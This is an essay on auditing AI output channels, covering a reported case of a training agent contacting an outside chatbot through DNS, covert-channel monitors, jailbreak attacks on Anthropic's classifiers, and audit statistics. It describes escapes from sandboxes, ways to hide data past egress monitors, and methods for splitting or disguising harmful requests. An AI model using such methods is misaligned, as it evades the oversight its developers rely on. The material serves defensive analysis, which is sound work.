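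On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching sent questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It restarted on 1 October, after adding blocks at two independent layers.

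OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the rule will stay until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. Besides the eleven days of lost training, the drawback is that these models can't train on live websites, which are useful for teaching a model to browse. A model in an offline imitation of the web can practise only on what the imitation contains.

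Removing a feature closes a channel only if no other path serves the same purpose, and few people would have listed DNS as an output channel. OpenAI therefore had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

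The rule also covers only one stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research from internal and external deployment. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Removing a channel suits training, where only the developer loses anything, but a browsing product needs access to the internet.

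### Blocking what the filter cannot read

Filters usually label outputs as either safe or unsafe. A developer can add a third label, unreadable, and withhold every output that gets it. This covers encodings that nobody anticipated, as long as the filter can detect that it can't read them.

When a service blocks every output its filter can't read, the harm depends on how much legitimate output it blocks. If the filter can't read 2 percent of the service's files, and one in 5,000 of those hides restricted content, the service blocks 20,000 files in every million to stop four. These figures are invented, but compressed archives and encrypted backups are common, and a service whose filter can't read Tajik would shut out Tajik speakers altogether. Extending the filter to more forms of output reduces the harm, so blocking works best as a temporary measure for a new medium.

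It does nothing about an answer that reads as harmless but means something else to the person who asked for it.

### Standard forms and budgets

Hiding a message requires a choice between outputs that look equivalent to everyone else, such as two synonyms or two orders for the fields of a data file. Converting every output to one standard form removes the choice. Metere's egress monitor, from May 2026, applies this to the messages an agent sends out. It is a defence against theft by an attacker who has taken over the agent with planted instructions but doesn't control the machine it runs on.

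Every outgoing text passes through up to ten stages, each of which can let it through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. The first stage strips invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order. A human reader loses nothing from these changes. A later stage replaces synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with a single standard version. Alternatively, a language model can rephrase the whole message, but this takes time and money, and instructions in the message might take over the model.

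Rewording does not protect against misuse, because it keeps the meaning, and it could damage a contract or a quotation, where the exact words matter.

#### A budget for each destination

The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination and refills it at a fixed rate. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry and subtracts that amount from the budget. In a common encoding that turns data into letters and digits, each character can carry six bits, so the monitor subtracts 6n bits for a block of n characters. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

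If a budget of 2,000 bits refills by 100 bits an hour, a 300-character block uses 1,800 bits, and a second one would have to wait 16 hours. But a 256-bit encryption key fits into 43 characters and uses only 258 bits, so it would go straight through. To stop the key, the budget would have to be smaller than 256 bits, which would also hold up any harmless encoded attachment of that length. The developer has to start from the smallest secret worth protecting, as Moskowitz and Kang argued. If each address has its own budget, an attacker who can receive messages at twenty addresses has twenty budgets, unless something else restricts where the agent can send.

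The timing of messages can carry information, so it needs its own limit. Metere found that rounding send times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant pace closed it. The constant pace is optional because it makes users wait.

The equivalent for a misuse filter is a cap on length. A cap hinders someone who needs a long procedure, but it also hinders everyone who wants a long report, and users can often get around it by asking for a document in parts.

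#### Altering unsigned media

Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish ordinary pictures and sound from files built to carry data, so the monitor checks for a cryptographic signature instead. Trusted programs, such as a chart generator, sign the files they make. The monitor passes signed files unchanged and alters all others.

In unsigned pictures, the monitor reduces each colour from 256 levels to 64. No colour value moves by more than two steps, which people can't see, but the change destroys data hidden in the two lowest-order bits. Data in higher bits can survive, and removing it would reduce visible quality more. In sound, the monitor deletes inaudible frequencies and very faint tones. Signatures are the weak point because an attacker who takes over a trusted program can make it sign anything until the program restarts.

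#### Measuring what is left

To measure residual capacity, Metere built fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, pictures or sound, and receivers that try to recover them after the monitor has acted. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones.

A common shortcut is to calculate capacity from the receiver's accuracy a as 1 − H(a). For a destroyed channel, the receiver is guessing, but in a finite test it might still get 51.6 percent right, and the shortcut would then report about 0.0007 bits per hidden bit. Mutual information also comes out slightly too high in small samples, so Metere subtracts a standard correction,

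(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where r and c are the numbers of possible hidden and recovered values and N is the number of bits tested. With two values each and 1,000 bits, the correction is also about 0.0007, which shows how little the apparent leak means.

With every stage active, the measured residual was zero for fourteen of the fifteen programs. The exception hides data in the average brightness of a series of pictures. Giving every picture the same brightness would close this channel but make dark and light charts the same grey. The monitor instead rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which limits each picture to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A sender could still leak a 256-bit key in 86 pictures, or in 256 pictures if the monitor allowed only two levels. Neither setting slows a sender who already uses only one bit per picture.

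The default setting is much weaker because it only makes changes that readers won't notice and blocks obvious passwords and keys. The other stages only record what they would have done. Four of the text channels therefore still operated at full capacity, though the monitor flagged them in every trial.

#### A benchmark by the designer

Metere works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor, and also wrote the attacks, the receivers and the scoring. Publishing runnable attacks is better than only claiming safety, because others can add their own attacks. But the benchmark can prove only that a channel is open, not that it is closed, because a score of zero shows only that these receivers failed.

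An attacker can signal through the order of a batch of pictures. The monitor replaces that order with one calculated from the pictures' contents, which Metere counts as leaving essentially zero capacity. That claim looks too strong even in theory, because the attacker also chooses the contents and so has some influence over the new order. The benchmark did not test this. The results are also inconsistent in places. For example, an illustration shows the first stage removing signals in the spacing between words, but the default setting, which includes that stage, left them intact.

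The benchmark doesn't measure how often full enforcement spoils ordinary messages, which a customer would want to know before switching it on. The monitor for pictures and sound works only if the customer adds a point that all outgoing media must pass through.

### Translating to text or reading the medium

For content that anyone can read, the developer has to inspect the meaning. One way is to convert every output to text, with OCR or speech recognition, and pass it to a single text filter. The developer then maintains one policy and can see the exact text the filter received. The other way is to use a monitor that processes the image or audio directly.

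Translating an output into text before filtering it adds a second step at which a violation can be missed. If the translation preserves the violation in 90 percent of violating outputs, and the text filter catches 95 percent of those, the combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. A better text filter can't raise recall above 90 percent. It also can't check a voice or a layout, because these are lost in translation to text.

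A direct monitor avoids both losses, but the developer has to train it for each medium, run it on larger inputs and find out separately where it fails. OpenAI's checks on generated pictures still missed one violation in eight in thinking mode. OCR and a good text filter may well do better than a direct monitor on dense text in a common script, but translating voices and diagrams into text is a poor choice.

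The two methods can also be used together. If a direct monitor has a recall of 80 percent and its misses are independent of the translator's, only about 3 percent of violations get past both. That is better than either method alone, even though the monitor is the weaker of the two. The gain disappears if both miss the same outputs, so combining methods helps more when they use different evidence. Some measurements of this are available from Anthropic's text classifiers.

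### Judging an answer with its request

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters trained on examples that AI models generated from a "constitution", the company's plain-language list of rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain chemical weapons. One filter checked the user's request and another checked the answer.

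The filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused far more harmless requests.

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless material, which the request classifier passed. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Some disguised answers made no sense without the request, so a classifier that checked only the answer could not recognise them.

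These attacks also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. In the product given earlier, the disguise lowers f but also lowers w. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

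The main change was an exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then judges the request and answer together in batches as the model writes. Anthropic paid testers to attack each version using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

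| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

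The first row is a later version of the original design, which explains why it refused much less than the 2025 system.

The counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, but they would have found two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Some test questions and payments changed between rounds, so even this comparison is rough.

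#### Reducing the cost

The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the old design, so Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens all traffic and passes on the roughly 10 percent that looks suspicious. Its false alarms use extra computing time but don't lead directly to refusals, so it can be oversensitive.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a harmfulness score, then smooths the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

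The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. A separate classifier then scored those exchanges, and the final score was

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would require roughly 1 percent more computing.

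Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence but not a guarantee. Paid testers also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The tests covered text about weapons, so they don't show how the design would do in other media. Judging the request with the answer should help with pictures and data files too, since a field that contains only "true" makes sense only with the question. It can't help when someone splits a harmful request into harmless pieces across separate conversations. Probes are promising because they don't have to decode the finished output and they use the model's own computation, which a much weaker outside filter couldn't match. But in Ivanova's experiment, a model's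 activations barely separated harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, and a probe might also fail on any format the model handles without recognising the harm.

### Logging and stopping

Logging alone doesn't stop anything, so its value depends on how quickly someone acts on the logs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new OpenAI rules for training runs required monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the run if they couldn't dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes.

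In the September incident, the monitor detected the agent's questions within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. That is much longer than the August rules seem to allow. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, output from frontier models in research also stops.

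At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, a leak that took two and a half hours to stop would release 9 million bits, and one that took 35 seconds would release 35,000. The faster stop would protect most of a large database, but 35,000 bits is still enough to hold more than 130 encryption keys. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so any data leaked before then would add to the total.

Review after the fact can also find misuse that a filter on one conversation would miss. OpenAI uses AI agents and people to look for misuse across several accounts at once, which could expose a user who collects harmless pieces of something harmful in separate conversations. However, this requires the company to keep and search records of what people asked for, and those records are worth stealing.

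### Training the model to decline

A developer wouldn't need a list of output channels if the model reliably declined to produce restricted content in any form. Training can also prevent much of the content that a filter would otherwise have to block. For example, OpenAI's thinking mode produced fewer violations, which made up for weaker image checks.

Safety training may not carry over from written replies to tool calls. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, even with safety instructions, the share of written refusals that came with a forbidden tool call ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude to 31.3 percent for DeepSeek. A developer could reasonably rely much more on a model with the lower rate, but would have to measure the rate to know which kind of model it had.

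Safety representations can carry over from text to generated images. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) took the internal pattern that separates safe from unsafe content in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, and applied it to four image generators. Unsafe pictures became less common in all four. The method that suppressed them most also tended to damage picture quality most. On one generator, a standard error score (lower is better) rose from 31.7 to 73.5. The study adjusted finished models rather than training them, and it doesn't show that a generator would refuse to write out instructions.

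Stronger training can also make a model refuse too much. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) examined existing methods that train models to reason about pictures safely by using another model's reasoning as the example. These methods reduced jailbreaks but often made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined a question about the Simpsons because it treated the cartoon family as sensitive personal information. To avoid this, the paper builds the training examples from the model's own responses. A filter's mistakes are easier to correct because the developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

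OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone during research, so it depends on containment and monitoring. After release, it relies more on alignment and classifiers because customers need the features that containment would remove.

Training and filters work well together when they fail on different requests. If a model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and the filter misses 10 percent of the results, only 0.2 percent of the requests succeed. A new medium can weaken both at once, because the developer trained the model and built the filter with the same familiar media in mind. If compliance rose to 60 percent and the filter missed 80 percent, 48 percent would succeed. Training can work without a list of channels, but the developer needs one to find out where training has failed.

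## What an audit at each release would require

A channel audit is a systematic search for every output channel of a system, followed by tests, measurements and a recorded decision on each one. Current AI rules include several parts of such an audit but do not require all of it. The US government went further with secure operating systems, requiring their developers to search for covert channels and report what they found.

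### Duties for secure operating systems

Under the 1985 criteria, developers had to analyse covert channels for a system to reach class B2 or higher. For class B2, as Gligor's handbook explains, they had to search thoroughly for storage channels and estimate or measure the maximum bandwidth of each. Class B3 added timing channels, and the top class, A1, added formal methods. The developer's documentation had to explain the trade-offs in restricting the channels and give the bandwidth of any known storage channel that could be used without showing up in the system's logs.

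Developers could estimate a channel's bandwidth on paper before restricting it, but they had to measure it afterwards to show that the restriction worked. The National Computer Security Center, which published the handbook, included a sample test plan for the directory channel in a companion guide. The plan covers the test conditions, test data, coverage analysis and results.

The handbook recommends a repeatable search method, so that independent evaluators who use it on the same manuals or code get the same list. It leaves the decision about how much leakage to accept to the accreditor, who approves a system for a particular setting and knows what secrets it will hold there.

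The closest current equivalent is SC-31, a control in SP 800-53, the security catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST. It requires an organisation to look for potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, according to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions: testing which channels people could exploit, reducing bandwidth to a limit the organisation chooses, and measuring bandwidth in operation. However, SC-31 is not in any of the catalogue's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so organisations that follow a baseline can leave it out.

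NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where information could cross between security domains, as in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An AI agent that reads company mail and browses the web similarly connects private data to outside networks. But SC-31 covers only covert channels, so an organisation could comply fully without ever checking the words in generated pictures.

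### What AI rules say about new output forms

The most detailed AI rules are in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its safety chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, with another year for models released before August 2025.

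Signatories to the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again before releasing a change that materially undermines their earlier reasons for accepting the risks. The code's examples of such changes include additional tools and new integrations into AI systems. They don't include a new output medium, but one would probably count if it materially changed what the model could do. An appendix lists the ability to process images, audio and video as a possible source of risk, alongside tool use and control of physical systems.

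The code is less clear about filters. Signatories must evaluate models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" and check how well their safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them. On a natural reading, a developer whose model can draw weapons instructions has to test its picture filter on pictures. But the code does not explicitly require testing the same content in every medium, and a developer might argue that a good result on text is enough.

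The chapter also applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it specifies four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A single cloned voice or leaked mailbox would usually fall outside the chapter's scope.

A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is similar to one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount. Adding speech to an existing model might leave every text score unchanged. The exemption would then depend on whether the developer has recognised speech as a relevant difference, which a channel audit would establish.

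#### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU code and a similar Californian law. It gives three examples of when OpenAI would update its report on a model: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It omits the EU code's example of additional tools, though tools could count as an integration. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The framework does not name any medium or output format as a trigger.

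OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities, such as those in biology and chemistry, and links safeguards to capability thresholds. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

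A capability threshold is a poor trigger for a channel audit because a new medium can weaken the filters without making the model more knowledgeable. A model that has already crossed the biology threshold in text crosses no further threshold when it gains speech output. Capability estimates can also be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

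Other developers have comparable policies. In its comparison with the EU code, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as a feature these policies share, with tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Such a schedule covers a new medium that arrives with a new model, but could miss one that the developer adds between tests. Companies revise these policies, so an auditor would have to check the current versions for rules on new output forms.

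### The audit step by step

The table sets out a proposed audit. Its parts have precedents, but the procedure as a whole is not an established standard.

| Step | Established practice | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Triggers | The EU code covers material changes, including new tools | Any new output form, regardless of capability scores |
| 2. Channel list | Analysts listed covert channels in secure operating systems | Ordinary outputs, and which filter reads each |
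| 3. Capability tests | OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity through drawn answers | The same test through every channel |
| 4. Filter recall | OpenAI measured how many violating pictures its checks caught | The same content in every medium and language |
| 5. Capacity | Required for covert channels from class B2 | Only where a specific secret is at risk |
| 6. Decision and owner | The EU code assigns responsibility for systemic risks | A named owner for each channel |
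| 7. Residual risk | The EU code and OpenAI require reasons for accepting it | A figure for each channel, with its uncertainty |
| 8. Monitoring | The EU code requires it after release | Regular checks of each filter in the live product |

#### Triggers and the channel list

The triggers for an audit should be facts that nobody has to estimate. A new medium, file type, tool or destination for the model's output, or a higher limit on its length, would trigger an audit. Replacing a filter or changing its settings should also trigger one, even if the model stays the same. A retrained model needs at least the capability tests again.

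The developer can use the matrix described earlier for the list. The EU code already calls for signatories to keep a detailed description of how the software components around a model feed into each other, and that description is a good place to start looking for indirect routes.

#### Capability tests

The capability tests show which paths on the list the model can use. The EU code requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and to give the model the tools it will have in use. A quick test with a plain prompt would therefore not be enough for the risks the code covers. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may get from the model later. An audit should do the same, particularly for a channel that looks safe only because the model scored badly.

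#### Recall on the same content

To measure recall, auditors can write a set of violating texts and produce each one in every medium. If the filter catches an item in chat but misses it in speech, the difference must come from the medium. Separate test sets for text and speech could differ in difficulty, so comparing results across them would be less informative.

The auditors need outputs that violate policy, rather than requests for them, because the output filter has nothing to inspect when the model refuses. They can convert violating texts into each medium themselves or use a version of the model without refusal training. Some harms, such as a cloned voice or a manipulative page layout, have no text equivalent, so each medium also needs its own tests.

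To measure false alarms, the auditors also need harmless outputs in each medium, including ones that resemble violations.

#### Capacity

Most ordinary output channels don't need a capacity figure, but one is useful when a known secret, such as a login code or a model's weights, could leave through a channel. In that case, the auditors should apply Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion to all the channels and all copies of an agent together. They should take the final measurement with the defences switched on, as is the practice for operating systems.

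#### Decisions and residual risk

For each channel, the developer chooses among the remedies in the previous section or accepts the risk, and records who decided. The EU code separates the executives responsible for a risk from those who monitor how the company manages it, and the monitors must not also run research or product development. Under the same separation, the head of the voice product would be responsible for fixing the speech filter, and somebody outside the product team would confirm that the fix worked.

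A statement of residual risk should include a number where possible. Suppose a product receives a million harmful requests for pictures each month, the model complies with 2 percent, and tests show that the filter misses at most 1 percent of the resulting pictures. Up to 200 violating pictures a month would get through. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and the statement should include that assumption.

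The EU code also asks for the foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For a picture channel, one such condition could be a score above some level on the next drawn-answer test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents of this kind before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, meaning comprehensive arguments from evidence, as a long-term aim.

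#### After release

A filter can stop working without anyone noticing, for example because an update lets files bypass it. The developer can detect this by regularly submitting known violations to the live product and checking that the filter blocks them.

Logs need to record the medium of each output and which filters inspected it. Gligor's handbook describes older systems whose logs recorded which program performed an operation and whether it succeeded, but not the variable that a covert channel used. As a result, auditors often couldn't distinguish a leak from normal activity. Even a complete log can't always show what leaked, since the sender may have encrypted it.

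### How many tests are enough

If a filter misses a fraction p of violations, the chance that it catches all of n independent test items is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.99 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. If the filter misses one item, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and the auditors would need 473 tests with only that one miss to bring it back to 1 percent.

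A bound for the whole product could hide a filter that fails completely in spoken Tajik, so each combination of medium, policy area and language needs its own 300 tests. For 4 media, 9 policy areas and 3 languages, that comes to

4 × 9 × 3 × 300 = 32,400 tests

The auditors need only 8,100 original texts, since each one appears in all four media. Adding a fifth medium later would require 8,100 more tests but little new writing beyond tests for harms specific to that medium.

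If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent in all 108 combinations, about five would still get a perfect score by luck. To be 95 percent confident in all 108 bounds at once, the auditors would need 764 tests for each, or 82,512 in total. Even a filter that missed only one item in 10,000 would have a 96 percent chance of at least one miss in the 32,400 tests. The audit therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens after a miss. One option is to fix the cause and retest that combination with new items.

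The items must also be independent. If the auditors make 300 items by rewording each of 30 texts ten times, and the filter treats all versions of a text alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 9.5 percent. The EU code mentions large enough samples and statistical significance as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but sets no minimum number of items.

Auditors need larger samples to measure false alarms because the acceptable rate is lower. To show that a filter blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless outputs, they must test about 3,000 harmless outputs and find none blocked. Harmless outputs are much easier to collect than violations.

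#### People who adapt

The 1 percent bound applies to outputs like those in the test set, but people who want to get past a filter don't choose their requests at random. Suppose the filter always misses one unusual page layout, which makes up 0.5 percent of the outputs the auditors sample from. A test of 300 outputs would include no examples of it about 22 percent of the time, so the filter could still get a perfect score. A user who discovers the layout could then request it every time and get past the filter.

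If developers adjust the filter until it passes a fixed set of test items, it may improve only on those items. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping part of the set secret and replacing it at each release.

To measure how well a filter resists attackers who adapt, auditors have to let skilled testers try for a long time and record the effort they need. Anthropic's paid testers spent about 1,700 hours on its final text classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. If successes came at a steady rate, the rate would be at most one per 570 hours of similar work, at 95 percent confidence. At that upper limit, 10,000 equally skilled people trying for an hour each would still be expected to succeed about 18 times. Outsiders may also be more skilled than the testers or have better tools, so auditors should report the hours, budget and testers' experience along with the result.

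### Objections

#### Cost and delay

Generating and checking 32,400 tests would cost $3,240, assuming ten cents each. Expert time would cost more. If someone has to spend five minutes confirming that each of the 8,100 texts violates policy, the work would take 675 hours, or about 17 weeks for one person, though most of the texts can be reused. Developers already spend much more on safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20 percent to the computing those runs need.

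The delay is a stronger objection. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and OpenAI released a new version of its image generator less than two months after the previous one. A full audit of each version would take about half that time. Auditing only what has changed would shorten the delay. For an update that affects one medium, 8,100 tests are enough unless that medium can be combined with others.

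A developer could also set stricter limits for the most serious harms. A bound of 5 percent takes only 59 tests per combination, so using it for seven policy areas and a bound of 1 percent for the two most serious reduces the total to 12,156 tests. Small companies would still find this hard, and the EU code allows them simpler procedures.

#### Incomplete lists

Millen (1987) observed that methods for finding covert channels had been successful but were "still not perfect", and analysts have less to work with in an AI model than in an operating system. An audit can't prove that no other channel exists, but it can show that the known ones have working filters. This is useful because most users will try the advertised features first.

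The auditors can also estimate how many channels they have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 20 channels, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy channels and overlook the same hard ones. It is therefore better at showing that a search is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If the lists had only three channels in common, for example, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams would need to keep searching.

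#### Combined channels

Testing each channel separately can miss harmful combinations, such as those in video with sound. Four media can combine in 11 ways, counting groups of two or more. Running 300 tests on each of these for every one of the 27 pairings of policy area and language would add 89,100 tests. Counted the same way, the nine output attributes in the hypothetical chat product can combine in 502 ways.

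Most of these don't need tests. The auditors can concentrate on the rows the developer has marked in the matrix for joint testing, and on any output another program will process automatically. Pieces collected over several conversations or accounts remain a problem. Before release, the auditors can check whether the developer's account monitoring detects a staged attempt, but they can't anticipate every way of dividing a task.

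#### Publication

If a public table showed low recall for one language in one medium, attackers would know where to start. The EU code handles this by giving the full report to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, a summary to the public that leaves out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The full report is itself dangerous because it must contain at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If each of the 108 combinations counted as an evaluation, the report would include at least 540 samples, many of them restricted content.

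Developers can also publish too little. When OpenAI reported that its monitor for biological content in pictures performed comparably to its text systems, outsiders couldn't tell whether both were good or poor. A developer could fix the worst gaps first, then publish recall for each medium and the number of tests, but keep the test items and remaining weak spots private. Attackers would learn something from the figures, but they can test a public product themselves, while business customers who rely on its filters may have no safe way to do so.

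#### Developers auditing themselves

According to NIST's guidance, developers are best placed to identify where covert channels might arise because they know the system. But they also want to release the product. On a secure operating system, an evaluator could repeat the developer's search and an accreditor could set the limits. Under the EU code, by contrast, the developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them.

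The code also requires external evaluators, unless the model qualifies for the exemption for similar models or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. A firm that earned most of its income from auditing one company would have trouble meeting that condition.

Private research groups are the most obvious candidates to do the audit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An embedded team could check a list of output channels against the actual software, which outside testers usually can't see. But OpenAI's governance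 framework says only that the company "may" seek outside expertise, so another release could go ahead without it.

Public bodies could also run the audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. A public institute could use the same secret test set on every company's products, which would make the results comparable. The institute would need staff who could test speech and video as well as text, in many languages.

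An auditor needs the complete product with customers' settings, and a version with as few safeguards as possible to produce the violating outputs. The EU code provides for access to such a version and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity. It does not specifically mention the filters' results for each output or the source code of the software around the model, which a channel audit also needs. If a picture is blocked, an auditor without the filters' results can't tell whether the model refused, the request check stopped it or the picture filter worked. An auditor who can't read the source code has to trust the developer's list of output channels.

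The auditor must also be free to report unfavorable findings. The EU code bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who test their models after release, as long as the evaluators follow the code's rules on security and disclosure. The code normally lets a signatory delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 working days.
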